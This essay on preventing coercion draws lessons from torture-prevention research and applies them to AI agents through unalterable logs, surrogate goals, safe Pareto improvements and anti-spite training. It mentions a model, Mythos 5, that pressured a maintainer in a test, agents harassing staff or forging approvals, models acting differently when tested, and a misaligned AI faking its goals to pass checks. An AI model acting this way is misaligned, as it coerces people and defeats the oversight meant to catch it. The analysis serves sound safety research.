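During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system with a similar danger. Often called Dead Hand, it was meant to guarantee a nuclear strike even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. The prospect of retaliation could deter an enemy, but the retaliation would have come too late to save anyone. An AI may likewise have an instrumental reason to commit itself to a threat, and that reason may be gone by the time people suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes a way to prepare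 for such failures so that they do less harm.

A threatener whose threat has failed has a reason to carry it out if it expects to bargain again with agents that judge it by its past conduct. If no such agents remain, it has no such reason, although an AI that has bound itself to the threat may cause the suffering anyway. This distinction follows from what the threatener can still gain, but confidence in it is moderate because there is little evidence on how readily AIs would bind themselves. If other agents could reliably inspect an AI that was still able to reconsider, it would no longer need to hurt anyone to show what it would do next time.

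## Removing the incentive

Governments and developers can weaken the incentive to inflict suffering by making abuse riskier or its results less useful, improving the alternatives, or reducing what an agent gains from threats. They can also try to keep an AI from wanting to hurt others as an end in itself.

### Safeguards in the first hours of detention

The most thorough study of what reduces torture is *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, a 2016 book by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley. It covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen, 2018) estimates that the research took at least 30 person-years.

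Carver and Handley scored safeguards in four areas: detention, prosecution of torturers, complaints, and monitoring by outsiders. They scored law and practice separately, because a prisoner can have a legal right to a lawyer and never see one. They also gave each country a yearly torture score, with up to three points for how common torture was, one more if it happened throughout the country, and another if it was especially severe. They explained on the website International Law Observer that they built their own score because they found too many false changes in the existing ratings. According to Petersen, one existing scale made torture look much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia.

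Countries with better safeguards in any of the four areas had less torture. But when Carver and Handley accounted for democracy, conflict, national income and population, only better detention practice was almost consistently linked to less torture. Good detention practice includes holding nobody in secret, telling the family where a prisoner is, letting him see a lawyer and a doctor, recording interrogations, and bringing him promptly before a judge. Complaints bodies such as ombudsmen had no detectable preventive effect.

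Detention safeguards may work well because they make torture less useful as well as riskier. The interrogator in the earlier example, who tortures without orders, expected to gain 3 from a forced confession and lose 1 in punishment. If judges rejected four in five forced confessions, his expected gain would fall to 0.6. He would then have no reason to use force, even if his chance of being caught stayed at 2 per cent.

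The study shows correlations, which may not be causal, because a government that has decided to stop torturing people will probably also let in more lawyers. Petersen adds that safeguards depend on one another, an effect Carver and Handley did not analyse. For example, a medical examination is little help to a prisoner who is afraid to tell the doctor what happened. Averaging good and bad monitoring programmes together may also hide how well the best ones work.

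### What happened in Mexico

Mexico's criminal justice reform provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Courts there had long accepted confessions however the police obtained them. The reform, which Congress approved in 2008, excluded any confession made without a defence lawyer present and required judges to check whether each detention was legal. A judge could therefore reject a confession without establishing that the police had tortured anyone.

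Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, used a 2016 government survey of 58,127 prisoners. Parts of the country had introduced the reform on 65 different dates between 2014 and June 2016, so they could compare how abuse changed in places with the reform and places without it.

Of the prisoners arrested before the reform, 56 per cent reported the kinds of torture that require equipment, training or a dedicated space, compared with 38 per cent of those arrested after it. However, torture was already declining across the country, and Magaloni and Rodriguez attribute only 4 to 6 percentage points of the difference to the reform. Beatings and threats fell by 5 to 8 points. Sending soldiers and federal police to help fight drug gangs had earlier raised torture by about 5 to 10 points.

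The reform helped people accused of organised crime less. The law still allowed the authorities to hold them for up to 80 days without charge. The survey reached only people in prison, so if judges released more torture victims, reports of torture would fall even if the police tortured just as often.

Magaloni and Salmón (2026), in *Fabricated justice*, repeated the comparison with a 2021 survey of about 60,000 prisoners. They found that the reform reduced torture by 8.5 percentage points from 58 per cent. When they tested a start date two years before the real one, they still found a fall of 4 points, so some of the decline may have started before the reform.

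They also found that the police had changed how they got convictions. "Before, we pressured the person. Now we pressure the paperwork," one police officer said. The share of prisoners who said that the prosecution had used drugs or weapons as evidence against them rose by 3 points from 17 per cent, and the share convicted of drug trafficking rose by 2 points from 22 per cent. The survey cannot show whether the police had planted the evidence, but during 18 months of fieldwork among prosecutors in Mexico City, one of the researchers saw many cases in which they had.

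The reform made forced confessions less useful without making the police better at investigating crimes, and the public still wanted convictions. Police who plant drugs instead of torturing a suspect can still send an innocent person to prison. Courts may also lead officials to conceal torture instead of stopping it, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*.

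### Equivalent safeguards for AI agents

These results all concern human officials, so applying them to AI is an inference. The equivalent of recording interrogations might be a log of an agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. The equivalent of banning secret detention might be a register of running agents, so that none operates unobserved. The equivalent of bringing a prisoner before a judge might be a limit on an agent's discretion, such as requiring someone outside the team to approve any decision to stop an employee's sick pay.

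A company could also cancel whatever an agent obtained through pressure. Suppose an agent harasses an accountant until she approves a payment. If she can appeal to a human who reverses the approval, the agent gains nothing. This safeguard probably carries over best because it does not require the agent to fear punishment.

However, removing the incentive works only if the agent responds to incentives. Mythos 5, the model that pressured a software maintainer in the AISI test, usually kept attacking in later simulations despite strong evidence that it should stop. Developers therefore need to block dangerous actions as well as remove the incentive for them.

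Outside inspection is also harder because a model may behave better when a situation looks like a test. Of the monitoring laws that Carver and Handley studied, the power to visit without warning had one of the strongest links with less torture. For AI, this suggests using tests that a model cannot distinguish from its ordinary work. Mexico's experience is also a reason to check what an agent does after someone stops it from applying pressure, since it might forge the accountant's approval instead.

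### Making other methods work better

Police who can solve crimes have less reason to force confessions. According to Petersen's account of Carver and Handley's book, torture increased in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan after the Soviet Union collapsed because Soviet investigators left and their replacements did not know how to solve crimes. Across the countries in the study, teaching police and doctors professional skills did more to prevent torture than human rights training alone.

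An alternative can be a better choice than torture even if it succeeds less often. In the earlier example, a garrison with no informants expected a gain of 5 from torturing a prisoner to find an arms store worth 100. Suppose it finds informants who succeed 20 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for torture, but involve a loss of 10 instead of 25. Using them has an expected gain of 10, so the garrison should stop torturing.

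But if the arms store is worth 1,000, torture yields 275 and the informants 190. An alternative that takes fewer resources but is less effective may therefore remove the incentive only when the stakes are low.

An AI also has less reason to frighten its engineers into agreeing if it can make an enforceable contract with them and offer something they want. An office agent has less reason to pressure an accountant if it can tell its manager that the payment will be late without being marked as having failed.

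The main objection is that better alternatives can also make coercion more effective. For example, a state can use surveillance to find out whom to threaten. Better sources of information therefore need limits on who can use them and for what.

### Refusing to give in

A threat benefits the threatener only if the target is likely enough to give in. If the target never gives in, the threatener can only lose. This is the reasoning behind refusing to pay ransoms, and behind the culture of resistance that Wantchekon and Healy recommended to prisoners.

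A refusal policy prevents threats only if threateners know about it, believe it and have not already committed themselves. Otherwise, some of them will carry out their threats.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats can reduce the number of threats and still increase suffering when the harm falls on other people. Suppose an AI that gives in receives ten threats a year and loses 10 units each time, for a total of 100. If it adopts a policy of refusal, only one threatener a year doubts the policy and makes a threat, but then carries it out. Refusing halves the AI's losses if the harm is 50 units, but makes them ten times as large if the harm is 1,000.

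Someone who favours refusal could answer that giving in attracts more threateners. If their number rose to 100 a year, an agent that gave in would also lose 1,000. But nobody knows how quickly the number would grow, or how often powerful AIs would misjudge each other.

Refusal also leaves the threatener worse off, which gives it a reason to commit before the target does. And a developer cannot assume that a model will follow a sensible policy by default. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that in initial tests of its scenarios on language models from 2023 and 2024, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in even to threats to do something harmless.

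### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is meant to limit the damage when a threat fails. The researcher Tobias Baumann introduced the idea in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposing that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to the things it cares about. Others could then threaten that goal instead of something that matters.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. His competitor Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent in advance to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and she is just as likely to make Bob leave the market.

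Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, that the advertisements would cost him $500, and that his agent gives in 60 per cent of the time. (All of these figures except the $100 are invented.)

| Alice's threat | Bob's loss if his agent gives in | Bob's loss if it refuses | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | $300 | $500 | $380 | $80 |
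| Burn money | $300 | $0 | $180 | $80 |

Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to oppose the arrangement. Bob can still lose his market, but the advertisements never run. If Alice had threatened to hurt people instead, a surrogate goal could have kept them from being hurt.

The arrangement can fail in several ways:

- Alice may not believe that the agent really cares about burned money. She would then threaten to run the advertisements.
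- She may have private reasons to prefer the original threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers threateners who know more than their targets about how carrying out a threat would affect their reputation. If running the advertisements really costs Alice only $80, threatening to run them is worth $88 to her. Bob's agent would have to give in to the money-burning threat about 63 per cent of the time to make it more attractive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.
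- Bob may act too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.
- Alice may want to hurt Bob for its own sake. Burning her own money would not satisfy her.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model identified a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original.

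The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. A surrogate goal should affect only how a model responds to threats, so the researchers tested 1,216 situations in which someone or something might burn money without making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models.

These results show that a model can respond consistently to both kinds of threat when it can only give in or refuse, but not that a real threatener would choose the harmless kind. It is also unclear how an agent should respond if it could defend itself, for instance by running its own advertisements, since burning money involves no accusations for it to answer.

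### Agreeing to a less harmful conflict

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the two sides would otherwise have behaved, so they need not agree on who would have won.

Disagreement about who would win can block an ordinary compromise. In Chicken, for example, each driver may expect the other to swerve, so neither wants to settle the matter with a coin toss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players could instead commit to a version of the game with the same strategic structure but better outcomes.

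| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves each player's preferences among the outcomes, including gambles between them, so both should choose as they would have before. If both dare, they now crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements come from an extra move, conceding, that this version of Chicken gives the second player. She would never choose it herself, but it produces a larger total payoff, which the players can share through payments.

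Two AIs could use a similar agreement to make a failed negotiation less destructive without deciding who deserves more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their original strategies would lead to a bad outcome for both.

Such agreements require commitments that both sides can trust, and the sides may disagree about which improvement to choose. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains. An AI might also bargain more aggressively if it knew that failure would do less damage, so the improvement is safe only if both sides commit to bargaining as they would have without it.

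### Training AIs to be less spiteful

Reducing spite would not remove an AI's instrumental reasons to make threats. But an AI without spite would not want to carry out a threat once it had nothing left to gain, unless it had committed to doing so. It would also lose less by settling peacefully, because a spiteful agent that settles gives up the satisfaction of hurting its rival.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes several changes to training:

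- Reward AIs for how well they do, not for whether they beat others, and give them some credit for benefiting others.
- Replace contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills.
- Filter out human examples of pointless retaliation, and tell the people who provide examples what to avoid.
- Search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour, and penalise it.

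The last of these needs a test that distinguishes spite from justified punishment. Developers may want an AI to punish a partner who breaks an agreement, since otherwise partners could break agreements freely. They will also want evidence that the changes do not make their systems less capable.

A less vengeful AI may be easier to exploit. In the earlier game, in which two agents could fight or yield, giving up visible spite lowers an agent's score when most opponents are ordinary and raises it when most are spiteful. If opponents cannot see the spite, giving it up does not change the agent's score against ordinary opponents.

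The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that exploitation is a risk but expects the effect to be fairly small. It thinks these changes are most likely to matter when developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, in which case the AI that got a worse deal would not be acting on people's behalf anyway. Spite could also stop well-intentioned AIs from forming alliances against dangerous ones, so reducing it might make the well-intentioned AIs harder to exploit as a group.

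It is less clear whether the changes would survive such a failure. The hope is that they would, because an AI tends to protect its goals once it has them. Suppose that early in training an AI acquires a habit of harming rivals, which later becomes a permanent goal. Removing the habit before then might make the final goal less spiteful, even if it was wrong in other ways. But developers would have to predict which habits their training produces and how those habits become goals.

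The order of training might instead matter little, so that an AI's goals depend mainly on what training rewards overall. Removing rewards for harming others could then help, if the AI really adopts the goals that training rewards. But an AI that understood its situation might only pretend to adopt them, so that developers wouldn't change its real goals. It could then pass every test for spite and still be spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI, but thinks it is worth trying because some of the changes may take little effort.
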